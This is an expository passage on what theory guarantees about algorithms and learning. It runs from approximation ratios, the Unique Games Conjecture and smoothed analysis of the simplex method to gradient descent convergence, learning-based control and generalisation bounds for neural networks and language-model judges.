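One such approach is to accept an answer that is provably near the best. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph, and the goal is to find the smallest one. One algorithm starts with an empty set, picks any edge the set doesn't yet touch, adds both of its ends, and repeats until no such edge is left. The edges it picks never share an end, so every cover, including the smallest, must contain at least one end of each. The algorithm takes both ends, so its cover is at most twice the size of the smallest. This factor of 2 is its approximation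 ratio. On a graph with one hub and many spokes, the algorithm picks the hub and one outer vertex, although the hub alone would do, so the ratio is exactly 2.

The Max-Cut problem is to split a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. For example, a teacher might want to divide a class in two so that as many pairs of quarrelling children as possible are apart. Tossing a coin for each child separates each pair with probability one half, which gives an approximation ratio of 0.5 on average.

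In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. It assigns each child a direction in a space with as many dimensions as there are children. A quarrelling pair whose directions form an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point opposite ways. Semidefinite programming, a standard technique, efficiently finds directions whose total score is as close to the maximum as desired. That maximum is at least the number of quarrelling pairs the best split separates, because any split can be represented by giving one group a single direction and the other group the opposite direction.

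The algorithm then cuts the space in half through the centre at a random angle, and each half becomes a group. The cut separates a given pair with probability θ/180, with θ in degrees. This probability is always at least about 0.878 times the pair's score, and the ratio is lowest when θ is about 134 degrees. The expected number of separated pairs is therefore at least about 0.878 times the highest score, and so at least about 0.878 times the number separated by the best possible split. This expectation is an average over the algorithm's random cuts, so the teacher doesn't need to assume anything about which children quarrel.

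### The Unique Games Conjecture

For years nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could improve on either ratio. It is NP-hard to guarantee more than about 0.941 of the best cut, or a vertex cover less than about 1.414 times the smallest. That left gaps between 0.878 and 0.941, and between 1.414 and 2. Subhash Khot's 2002 Unique Games Conjecture, if true, implies that the known algorithms already achieve the best possible ratios.

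A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable in a pair determines the value of the other. If the values are the digits 0 to 9, a constraint might be that y equals x plus 3, starting again from 0 after 9. When all the constraints can hold at once, it's easy to find a solution by trying each of the ten values for one variable and following the constraints to the rest. But if even 1 per cent of the constraints have to fail, following them may lead to contradictions, and it's unclear which ones to give up.

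OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture on October 6, 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the release, gives the exact theorem. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and ½, there is a fixed set of values and a polynomial-time translation from 3SAT into unique games over those values. If the formula has a solution, at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints can be satisfied at once. If it has none, at most a share δ can. When ε and δ are both 0.01, these shares are 99 per cent and 1 per cent. An efficient algorithm that satisfied even 2 per cent of the constraints whenever 99 per cent could be satisfied would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve 3SAT.

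Together with theorems that others had already derived from the conjecture, this settles both ratios. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement on 0.878 for Max-Cut or on 2 for vertex cover. For Max-Cut, the hard task is to distinguish graphs in which about 84.5 per cent of the edges can cross between the groups from graphs in which at most about 74.2 per cent can. These two percentages are, respectively, the score and the separation probability at the worst angle for Goemans and Williamson's method. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026), a guide to the collection, lists separate proofs of both limits that do not rely on the conjecture.

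An internal OpenAI model produced the proof, one of 722 manuscripts released that day. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the model had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. The proof of the conjecture comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This version fills 475 files and includes new formal proofs of several earlier theorems that the proof relies on.

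The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the released proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, but she could not read the paper without AI help. She called its central construction "completely new" and bizarre. So mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true before they could explain why.

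### The simplex method

A correct worst-case theorem can still be a poor guide to how an algorithm performs. The best-known example is the simplex method, which companies have used since the late 1940s to plan production and transport. It solves linear programs, which are problems of maximizing a weighted sum of variables, such as total profit, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as hours of labour. The points within these limits form a shape with flat sides, and if there is a best point, at least one corner is a best point. The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no edge leads to a better one. A pivot rule determines which edge it takes.

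In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps. With two variables, x lies between 0 and 1, y lies between x/4 and 1 − x/4, and the goal is to maximize y. The corners are (0, 0), (1, 0.25), (1, 0.75) and (0, 1). An edge connects the first corner directly to the last, where y is largest. But if the method changes x whenever that raises y, it goes through all four corners. Adding a third variable z, between y/4 and 1 − y/4, turns the shape into a squashed cube, and under the corresponding rule the method goes through all eight corners. Each further variable doubles the number of corners. With 50 variables, the method takes about 1.1 quadrillion steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second.

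*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that, in practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. For almost every major pivot rule, researchers have found problems on which the method takes exponentially many steps, yet it remains a standard part of linear programming software. Other algorithms for linear programs have had polynomial worst-case guarantees since 1979, but they have not replaced it.

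In November 2026, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which stated that a path of polynomial length always joins any two corners. This ruled out the hope that a cleverer pivot rule would fix the worst case, because no rule for choosing edges can help if even the shortest path is too long. Kalai had led a public attempt to settle the question in 2010 (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). But Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that the number of dimensions in the smallest counterexample is a one followed by ten billion billion zeros, and that real software does not move strictly from corner to corner anyway.

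### Adding noise to the worst case

Theorists first tried to explain the method's speed by averaging over random linear programs. They proved that the average number of steps is polynomial, but linear programs that arise in practice have a structure that random ones lack, so the result explained little about the method's speed on them.

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise called smoothed analysis. An opponent chooses the worst linear program they can, scaled so that its numbers are at most about 1. Chance then adds a small random error to every number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed running time is the expected number of steps after this change, for the opponent's best choice:

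smoothed time = max over inputs A of E[steps on A + noise].

As σ shrinks to zero, the smoothed time approaches the worst case. When σ is large, the noise outweighs the opponent's choice of input, and the smoothed time becomes the average case. If the smoothed time is low even for small σ, a slight random change usually turns a bad input into an easy one, so bad inputs must be rare.

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed time. For d variables and n constraints, their bound was proportional to σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. With 10 variables, 20 constraints and σ = 0.01, that is about 10²²⁷, ignoring constant factors. The shape defined by the constraints has at most 184,756 corners, since ten constraints determine each one, so the bound is not useful at this size. It mattered because it showed that the growth is polynomial.

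Later researchers brought the bound down in stages. Bach and Huiberts reached σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4), which is roughly 40,000 in the same example, again without constants. They also proved that, for some inputs with very many constraints, even the shortest path between two corners grows almost as fast as σ^(−1/2) when the noise shrinks, so no simplex method can depend much less on the noise than theirs does. Their bound is still far above the few dozen steps expected for such a small problem.

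The assumption about noise is also open to question. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) objects that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the entries in most practical linear programs are nonzero, but the noise makes all of them nonzero. If the noise affects only the nonzero entries, the Klee–Minty examples still take exponential time under a common pivot rule. The theory also gives better guarantees for noisier data, but software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible. In one real linear program, random changes of 0.1 per cent to the coefficients of a single constraint made the original solution violate it by 150 per cent on average. Those coefficients evidently depended on one another in a way that independent noise destroys.

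Bach and colleagues instead took their assumptions from practice, using textbooks, manuals, source code and interviews with the developers of several solvers. Working software scales its inputs, accepts solutions that violate constraints by a tiny amount, and often shifts the constraints' limits slightly at random. They included these features in their model and proved that the simplex method runs in expected polynomial time. Because the random shift is part of the algorithm, the proof no longer depends on noise in the user's data.

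### A known procedure and a definition of success

Proofs like these depend on the details of a procedure. The factor of 2 for vertex cover holds because the chosen edges never share an end. That reasoning doesn't apply to an algorithm that repeatedly picks the vertex touching the most uncovered edges. This algorithm seems more sensible, and it finds the smallest cover for the hub and spokes, but on some large graphs its cover is more than twice the smallest, and the ratio grows without limit as the graphs get larger.

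The proofs also need a mathematical definition of success. We can check whether a set of vertices touches every edge and count the vertices in it. Recognising a pedestrian has no such definition, so theorems about image classifiers have to address narrower properties.

Even when a property is defined exactly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has that property, unless all programs have it or none do. This is Rice's theorem, from the 1950s. Fortnow remarks that people have still known how most well-designed programs work, or at least how they should work, but that with neural networks they can mostly only look at inputs and outputs. Rice's theorem does not rule out checking an ordinary network, because the network takes a fixed number of steps, but checking it for every input in a region is NP-hard in general.

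Gradient descent is much easier to describe than the network it produces, and its success is measured by a number, the loss. Theorists can therefore analyse it much as they analyse the simplex method, by asking how many steps it needs and how close it gets to the lowest loss.

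## What does gradient descent itself guarantee?

The convergence theorems for gradient descent depend on the shape of the loss, seen as a function of the weights. The loss is smooth if its slope changes gradually, so that its curvature never exceeds some number β. It is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. For a smooth convex loss and a fixed step size η of at most 1/β, Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove that after T steps

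L(w_T) − L* ≤ ‖w₀ − w*‖² / (2ηT).

Here L* is the lowest possible loss, w₀ is the list of starting weights, and w* is a list of weights with the lowest loss. If η is 0.1 and w₀ is a distance of 3 from w*, the gap is at most 45/T, which is 0.45 after 100 steps and 0.045 after 1,000.

One proof uses the Lyapunov function ‖w_t − w*‖²/(2η) + t · (L(w_t) − L*), which never increases during training. At t = 0 it equals ‖w_0 − w*‖²/(2η), so after t steps the gap L(w_t) − L* is at most ‖w_0 − w*‖²/(2ηt). A weaker theorem for stochastic gradient descent shows that the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

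### Without convexity

Linear regression has a convex loss, but neural networks generally don't. For example, a network with two weights in a row multiplies its input x by a and then by b. If its only training example has input 1 and target output 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². This loss is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but ½ at their midpoint, a = b = 0. It isn't convex, because a convex loss can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

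For a smooth loss that isn't convex, a step with η = 1/β still lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2β), where g is the gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights. The loss can't fall below zero, so its total fall over T steps is at most the initial loss L₀, and ‖g‖² must be at most 2βL₀/T at one or more of those steps. Gradient descent therefore always reaches a point where the gradient is small, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that this is the best possible guarantee without further assumptions. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) states that if gradient descent runs forever, the gradient is zero at any point the weights keep returning arbitrarily close to.

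Such a point can be a poor solution. In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero at a = b = 0, where the output is 0 for every input. Gradient descent with small steps from a = 1, b = −1 converges to this point. It is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Lee, Recht and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent with small steps almost never ends at a saddle of this kind if the starting weights are random. But it may still end at a poor local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere. The theorem also covers only the loss as a function of the weights, not the network's output on inputs outside the training set.

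No efficient training method can always find the best weights, unless P equals NP. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network of three units, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. Two units read the inputs and the third combines their outputs. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights make this network fit a given set of examples. Like other hardness results, theirs concerns worst-case training sets. It also concerns a network with no spare units, whereas a network with as many hidden units as training examples can memorise the answers.

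### Very wide networks

If a network has enough units in each layer, theorists can prove that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero. The proofs work by showing that a small gradient implies a small loss. In the two-weight network, ‖g‖² is exactly 2(a² + b²) times the loss. As long as a² + b² stays above some positive number μ,

L − L* ≤ ‖g‖² / (2μ).

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, or gradient dominance. Wherever it holds, there are no saddle points or poor local minima. Garrigos and Gower prove that if a smooth loss satisfies it everywhere, gradient descent with step size η ≤ 1/β shrinks the gap by at least a fraction ημ at every step, whether or not the loss is convex.

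With many training examples, a matrix K takes the place of a² + b². Its entry for each pair of examples measures how much a step that changes the output on one also changes the output on the other. Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced K in 2018 and called it the neural tangent kernel. If e is the list of errors on the training examples, one small step turns it into roughly e − ηKe. K normally changes along with the weights, but Jacot and colleagues showed that, with suitable scaling, each weight moves less as the layers get wider, and that K stays fixed in the limit of infinite width. The errors then follow a linear system, like the ones control engineers analyse. They shrink to zero if every eigenvalue of K (the factor by which it stretches a list in one of its principal directions) lies between 0 and 2/η.

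These proofs require impractically wide networks. In an early proof by Simon Du and colleagues, the number of hidden units grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples, so 1,000 examples would require about 10¹⁸ units, ignoring other factors. The simplest form of the argument also needs at least as many weights as training examples, but developers usually train large language models on many more words than the models have weights. Finally, K changes a great deal in networks of ordinary size because they learn which features of the input matter, and a theory with a fixed K leaves out this learning.

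### The edge of stability

All these theorems require a small step size η. If the loss has curvature c in some direction, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηc, so the distance shrinks only if c is below 2/η. The largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, must therefore stay below 2/η. The same calculation gives the limit on the gain of a feedback loop.

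Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while they trained many kinds of network, using every training example at each step. The sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η, then hovered there or just above. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When the researchers reduced the step size partway through training, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new, higher value of 2/η.

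Gradient descent can use steps small enough for the theorems to apply, but training is then very slow. For one standard image classifier, the sharpness rises from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when it is trained with tiny steps. To satisfy the theorems' condition throughout training, the step size must be below 0.0009, which means at least 16,622 steps. Training with a step size of 0.16 took 329.

The two-weight network shows how training can recover from a step size that is too large. At a = 2.2 and b = 0.5, the sharpness is about 5.1, which is above the limit of 4 for η = 0.5. The error ab − 1 starts at 0.10, moves to −0.15, 0.22 and −0.34, and keeps swinging more widely until it reaches −0.94. But these swings reduce a, which lowers the sharpness below 4. The error then shrinks toward zero, and the weights settle near a = 1.59 and b = 0.63, where the sharpness is 2.9. Cohen and colleagues suggest that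 training at the edge of stability may be a never-ending series of much smaller episodes like this.

Language models behave similarly in many cases. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, which is what the classical theory analyses, and simulated training on it with various step sizes. At many checkpoints the simulation began to diverge close to the step size in use, while the real training continued. This did not happen when each step used few examples, or after the step size was cut enough. They also found that the loss always curved downwards in some direction, which alone makes the approximation diverge at any step size, so they had to correct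 for this before testing the effect of step size.

Theorists have explained parts of this. For classification with logistic-type losses, they have proved that gradient descent with large steps can go through an unstable phase before the loss falls steadily. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) analyses large steps in stochastic gradient descent, but its results are about the loss and do not explain how the sharpness changes. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives an equation for the path of the weights with the oscillations averaged out. The equation accurately predicts the training of small networks, but solving it for large ones takes too much computation, and it may not work for networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Cai and colleagues write that there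 is still no unified understanding.

### Different networks with the same loss

Even a complete theory of how training lowers the loss would not be enough to predict which function the network learns. Suppose a program estimates the temperature of a room as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two sensors, and both sensors were exact in all the training records. Any weights that add up to 1 then give zero loss. This loss is convex, so the strongest theorems apply. Because the two readings are always equal in training, every step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If they start at 3 and 0, they end at 2 and −1. If the room is then at 20 degrees and a fault makes the second sensor read 10, the program with equal weights estimates 15 degrees, and the program with weights 2 and −1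 estimates 30.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated images. Models that detect eye disease in photographs also diverged on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Generalisation bounds don't help here, because they assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Controllers trained by trial and error have a similar problem. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) notes that those trained with the same reward can behave very differently, and that the result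 may even depend on the random seed of the simulated environment.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Theorists have proved much more about learning for one class of control problems. In these problems, the state follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where A and B are matrices and w is random noise. Engineers can calculate the linear-quadratic regulator, u = −Kx, if they know A and B, but the problem is harder if they don't.

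Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, estimate A and B from data, bound the error of the estimates, and design a controller that works for every system within that error. They run N experiments with random commands, each starting from x = 0, and fit the matrices by least squares. For large enough N, the error in B is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

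16 · (σ_w/σ_u) · √((n + 2p) · ln(36/δ) / N),

where n is the number of state variables, p is the number of commands, and σ_w and σ_u are the typical sizes of the noise and of the test commands. With one state variable, one command, and noise a tenth as strong as the commands, 10,000 experiments limit the error to 0.07 with 95 per cent confidence. Halving this limit takes four times as many experiments.

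Here a theorem, rather than an engineer's judgement, determines how large the allowance for model error should be, provided the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. With enough experiments, the resulting controller stabilises the real system with high probability, and the performance gap between it and the best possible controller shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments. In a simulated example, controllers designed without this allowance often made the loop unstable, even with plenty of data.

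Policy gradient skips the model and applies gradient descent to the controller itself, with the cost as the loss. For the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u = −kx and a total cost of x² + u² summed over all steps from x = 1, the cost is

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²).

The cost is lowest, about 1.95, at k ≈ 0.79. It grows without limit as k approaches 0.2 or 2.2, and the loop is unstable outside that range. With three or more state variables, the cost may not be convex, because the average of two controllers that stabilise the system can fail to stabilise it.

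In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved that the cost nevertheless satisfies gradient dominance if the starting states vary in every direction. Every controller with zero gradient is therefore optimal. Gradient descent converges to the optimum if it starts from a controller that stabilises the system and takes small enough steps. How small the steps must be depends on the starting cost, because the curvature has no upper limit near the unstable region. In the example, the slope at k = 0.25 is about −207, so a step size of 0.01 would take k to 2.3 and make the loop unstable.

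Fazel and colleagues also proved that the algorithm converges with high probability when it doesn't know A and B and estimates the gradient by simulating slightly altered controllers. *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Li and Xie, 2026) presents a method that needs only a nearly constant number of interactions with the system per step. This method too keeps the loop stable throughout with high probability.

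When sensors measure only part of the state, the cost also has non-optimal points where the gradient is zero. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Zheng and Tang, 2026) proved that none of these points is a local minimum if the controller has as many internal state variables as the system. This can fail if the controller has fewer. However, the optimum is the LQG controller, so training could reach it and still produce a controller with almost no stability margin, as in Doyle's counterexample.

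These proofs depend on the systems being linear. A linear system responds in proportion to the push it receives, so data from one range of states determine its behaviour in every other. A change of variables can also make the design problem convex, and Zheng and Tang use this hidden convexity in their proof. Finally, an unstable loop has infinite cost, so any controller with a finite cost keeps the loop stable. A low training loss gives no such guarantee about how a classifier behaves on other images.

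In *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026) extend some of this to a neural network in a very simple case. They add a network with one hidden layer to a controller that already stabilises a system with a single state variable. The network has no constant terms, so it can only apply one gain when the state is positive and another when it is negative. They prove that, with enough hidden units, suitable starting weights and small enough steps, every controller during training keeps the system stable and both gains converge to the optimum, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The optimal controller is linear, so the network cannot improve on the ordinary regulator.

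For most systems that people want to control with neural networks, no such theorem exists. Schoellig and colleagues' table of learning methods lists robust stability among the guarantees available with linear regression, which Dean and colleagues used. For model-free reinforcement learning, which includes policy gradient, it lists "none intrinsic". These methods need little knowledge of the system and do not explicitly model their own errors. Fazel and colleagues' theorem covers one such method but assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, so it doesn't apply when the same method trains a neural network to make a robot walk.

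## What do statistics guarantee about data the network has not seen?

A low training loss shows only that a model fits its training examples. Statisticians use generalisation bounds to extend this result to new data. These bounds limit the gap between the model's training error (the share of training examples it gets wrong) and its true error (the share it would get wrong among endless new examples from the same source).

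### A bound from the length of a description

Suppose someone picks a model first and then tests it on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). With 50,000 examples, the true error is at most about half a percentage point above the measured error, with 95 per cent confidence.

Training invalidates this argument because it uses the examples to choose the model from a huge number of candidates. If a million people each toss a fair coin twenty times, at least one of them will probably get twenty heads by luck. Similarly, some candidate may fit the training examples without having learned anything.

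To allow for this, statisticians divide the permitted risk of failure among all the candidates. They write each possible model as a string of bits, in a code where no string is the beginning of another. If C is the length of a model's string, the values of 2^(−C) for all the models then add up to at most 1. Each model gets a failure probability of δ · 2^(−C), so the total is at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ · 2^(−C) and solving for t gives

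true error − training error ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every model at once, including the one that training picks. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the examples, because otherwise one could assign a one-bit codeword to whichever model training picks.

A network with 250,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 8 million bits to describe. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the gap between its training error and true error is at most 7.4. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound is true but vacuous. If the same network can be described in 5,000 bits, the gap is at most 0.19, and a training error of 2 per cent guarantees a true error of at most 21 per cent. In general, the bound falls below 1 only when the description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example.

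### Networks that can memorise anything

Before deep learning, theorists usually measured the capacity of a whole class of models, such as all the functions that a network of a given shape can compute. The best-known measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. If this number is small compared with the number of training examples, a good fit to them is unlikely to be due to chance.

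In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang, Recht and colleagues showed why this fails for deep networks. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. Standard image classifiers still reached zero training error, with almost no change to the training procedure. On new pictures they did no better than guessing, because the random labels had no relation to the pictures. If a bound on the error on new pictures depends only on a network's shape and its training error, it must be the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels. Guessing among ten classes is wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the bound must be at least 90 per cent, which makes it useless for the network trained on the true labels.

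The compression bound can distinguish the two cases. Random labels in ten classes carry 3.3 bits each, so describing a network that has memorised them almost always takes at least 3.3 bits per example, which puts its bound above 1. A network that has learned the true labels may have a much shorter description.

Other theorists based their bounds on the size of the trained weights instead of their number. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) calculates such a bound on the error of two ordinary image classifiers. The bound was 314 million per cent for a network that classifies handwritten digits with a test error of 0.5 per cent, and 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent for one trained on CIFAR-10.

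Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that the method of proof may be the problem. Most of these proofs rely on uniform convergence, which means that on nearly every possible training set, training error is close to true error for every model in some set at once. They found a case where the method doesn't work even if that set of models is restricted to the networks that gradient descent produces.

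In one example, points lie on two spheres with the same centre in 1,000 dimensions, one slightly larger than the other, and a network learns to tell which sphere a point is on. After training, it classifies almost all new points correctly. But if each training point is moved to the nearest point on the other sphere and relabelled to match, the network misclassifies all the moved points. This moved set is just as likely to be drawn for training as the original set. A uniform convergence proof must therefore allow for a network that has almost no true error but misclassifies its entire training set, so the proof's bound on the gap between true error and training error is nearly 1.

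Their argument applies to bounds that limit the gap in both directions for the unmodified trained network. Most bounds that have worked are for a simplified or randomised version of the network.

### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes theory, which dates from the late 1990s, replaces the single model with a probability distribution Q over models. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) For each prediction, one draws a fresh set of weights from Q. Before seeing the data, the theorist also fixes a second distribution P, called the prior. One version of the theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

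average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

Both averages are over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If P gives each model a probability of 2^(−C) and Q always picks the same model, the divergence is C ln 2, and the bound becomes the compression bound with a slightly larger second term.

Randomness helps because a network often works almost as well when its weights are slightly off, so most of their digits don't matter. Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve centered on its starting value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training moves the weight by 0.05, and the network tolerates noise with the same standard deviation as the prior. The divergence for this weight is 0.05²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.125, or 0.18 bits instead of 32.

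In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this idea to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. One of their networks had about 470,000 weights and was trained to sort 55,000 handwritten digits into two groups. They adjusted Q to minimise the bound, which came to 16 per cent for a randomised network with a test error of about 3 per cent. The divergence was about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 weights. With random labels the bound was vacuous, as it should be, because random labels cannot be predicted.

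### Bounds for language models

Language models have far more weights, which makes short descriptions harder to find. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shortens the description, but developers often train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. At that ratio, the description takes a fifth of a bit per token whatever the model's size, so the guaranteed gap doesn't shrink as models grow.

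Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a shorter description by recording how a model was trained instead of its weights. A "student" model uses a random seed to generate candidates for its next batch of training text. A "teacher" model, which trains on real text, selects one of the candidates by a rule that makes the selected text look like the teacher's own output. The description records only the selected candidate's number. When the two models nearly agree, the teacher usually selects one of the first few candidates, whose number takes few bits to record. Anyone with the seed and the list of numbers can repeat the student's training and get exactly the same weights. The length of the list depends on how much the student had to learn from the teacher, not on how many weights it has.

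Measured this way, larger models need fewer bits to reach a given loss, so their bounds can improve with size. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 2 billion characters of web text. The loss was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the character that comes next. As the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38. A loss of 1.38 corresponds to a typical p of 25 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing among the 96 possible characters. The bounds also improved with size for models of up to about a billion weights trained on a larger collection.

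These bounds apply to the student, not the teacher. Producing the actual list would take impossibly long, because the search for a suitable candidate grows exponentially with the disagreement between the two models. The theorem still holds, because it only requires that a short description exist. More importantly, the theorem covers only what might have come next at each point in the training text, not new documents. It also concerns only how well the model predicts text, so a model with an excellent bound may still write false or dangerous things.

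A bound is easier to prove for a small change to an existing model, because the existing model adds nothing to the description as long as nobody used the new examples to build it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained it by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. They then trained a compact version to imitate the result by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values.

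For mathematics, this adjustment took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 problems, so the compression formula gives a gap of 7.7 percentage points. About three more points account for the randomness of the model's answers and for measuring its training accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems. Zhu and colleagues did the same for programming, general knowledge and database queries. Across the four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compact version's measured accuracy. The compact version was 84 to 97 per cent as accurate as the fully trained one. But many of the problems come from public collections, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply if Qwen had already seen some of them in its earlier training.

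Companies also use language models as judges to decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe to show. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted several such judges with extremely small changes. For one judge with 8 billion weights, the smallest change took 80 bits, about as much as ten letters of text. Another judge, Qwen3Guard 8B, had a test error of 16.2 per cent and a bound of 16.9 per cent with 300,567 labelled examples. With 792 examples from a different collection, the test error was 15.8 per cent and the bound 36.0 per cent. LoRA, the usual way of adapting such a model, changes many more numbers. It lowered the test error on the smaller collection to 9.7 per cent, but its bounds were vacuous on every collection.

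A prompt is another kind of small change. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a good prompt for detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used a language model as the prior, so a prompt counts as short if the model assigns it a high probability. The best bound on the error was 47 per cent, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11 per cent. That bound is only just below the 50 per cent error expected from tossing a coin. A long, detailed prompt that they optimised for accuracy alone had a vacuous bound of 163 per cent.

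### Keeping some examples back

A much simpler way to get a guarantee is to test the model on examples it didn't train on. The model doesn't depend on those examples, so C is zero in the compression formula. With 4,096 fresh mathematics problems, the gap would be at most 1.9 points for a network of any size, without compression. Holding out 200 of the 792 safety examples would limit the gap to 8.7 points, whereas the bound for the compressed judge was 20 points above its test error.

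Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data are scarce, so developers may need all of them for training, and that a test on held-back examples does not show why a model generalises. The second reason seems stronger, because compression bounds help explain how a network with more weights than training examples can do well on new data. A developer who only wants a figure for the error on new data can usually get a better one from a test.

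Some researchers want bounds that apply to trained networks without any modification. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) divide the space of possible pictures into 200 regions. Their bound is the training error plus an allowance calculated from how the training pictures are spread among the regions. ConvNeXt Large, a network with 198 million weights, has a test error of 15.6 per cent on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs. Its bound was between 30 and 40 per cent, depending on the choice of regions.

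However, the allowance does not depend on the network. With the simplest choice of regions, it is 36.7 points for each of the 30 networks in the paper. A program could store every training picture with its label and answer wrongly on all other pictures. Its training error would be zero, so its bound would be 36.7 per cent, but its true error would be practically 100 per cent. The theorem is supposed to cover models that depend on the training pictures, as this program does, so the theorem can't be correct as stated, and the figures for the 30 networks are not guarantees.

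Bazinet and colleagues use a sounder method, which bounds the network's error through a simpler second model that has a good bound of its own. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the second model is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's true error is therefore at most the second model's true error plus the rate at which they disagree, and one can estimate that rate from new, unlabelled pictures. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.8 per cent, a compressed second model gave a bound of 35 per cent. They got the best bound, 17 per cent, by training a second model on a random part of the data and bounding its error with an ordinary test on the rest.

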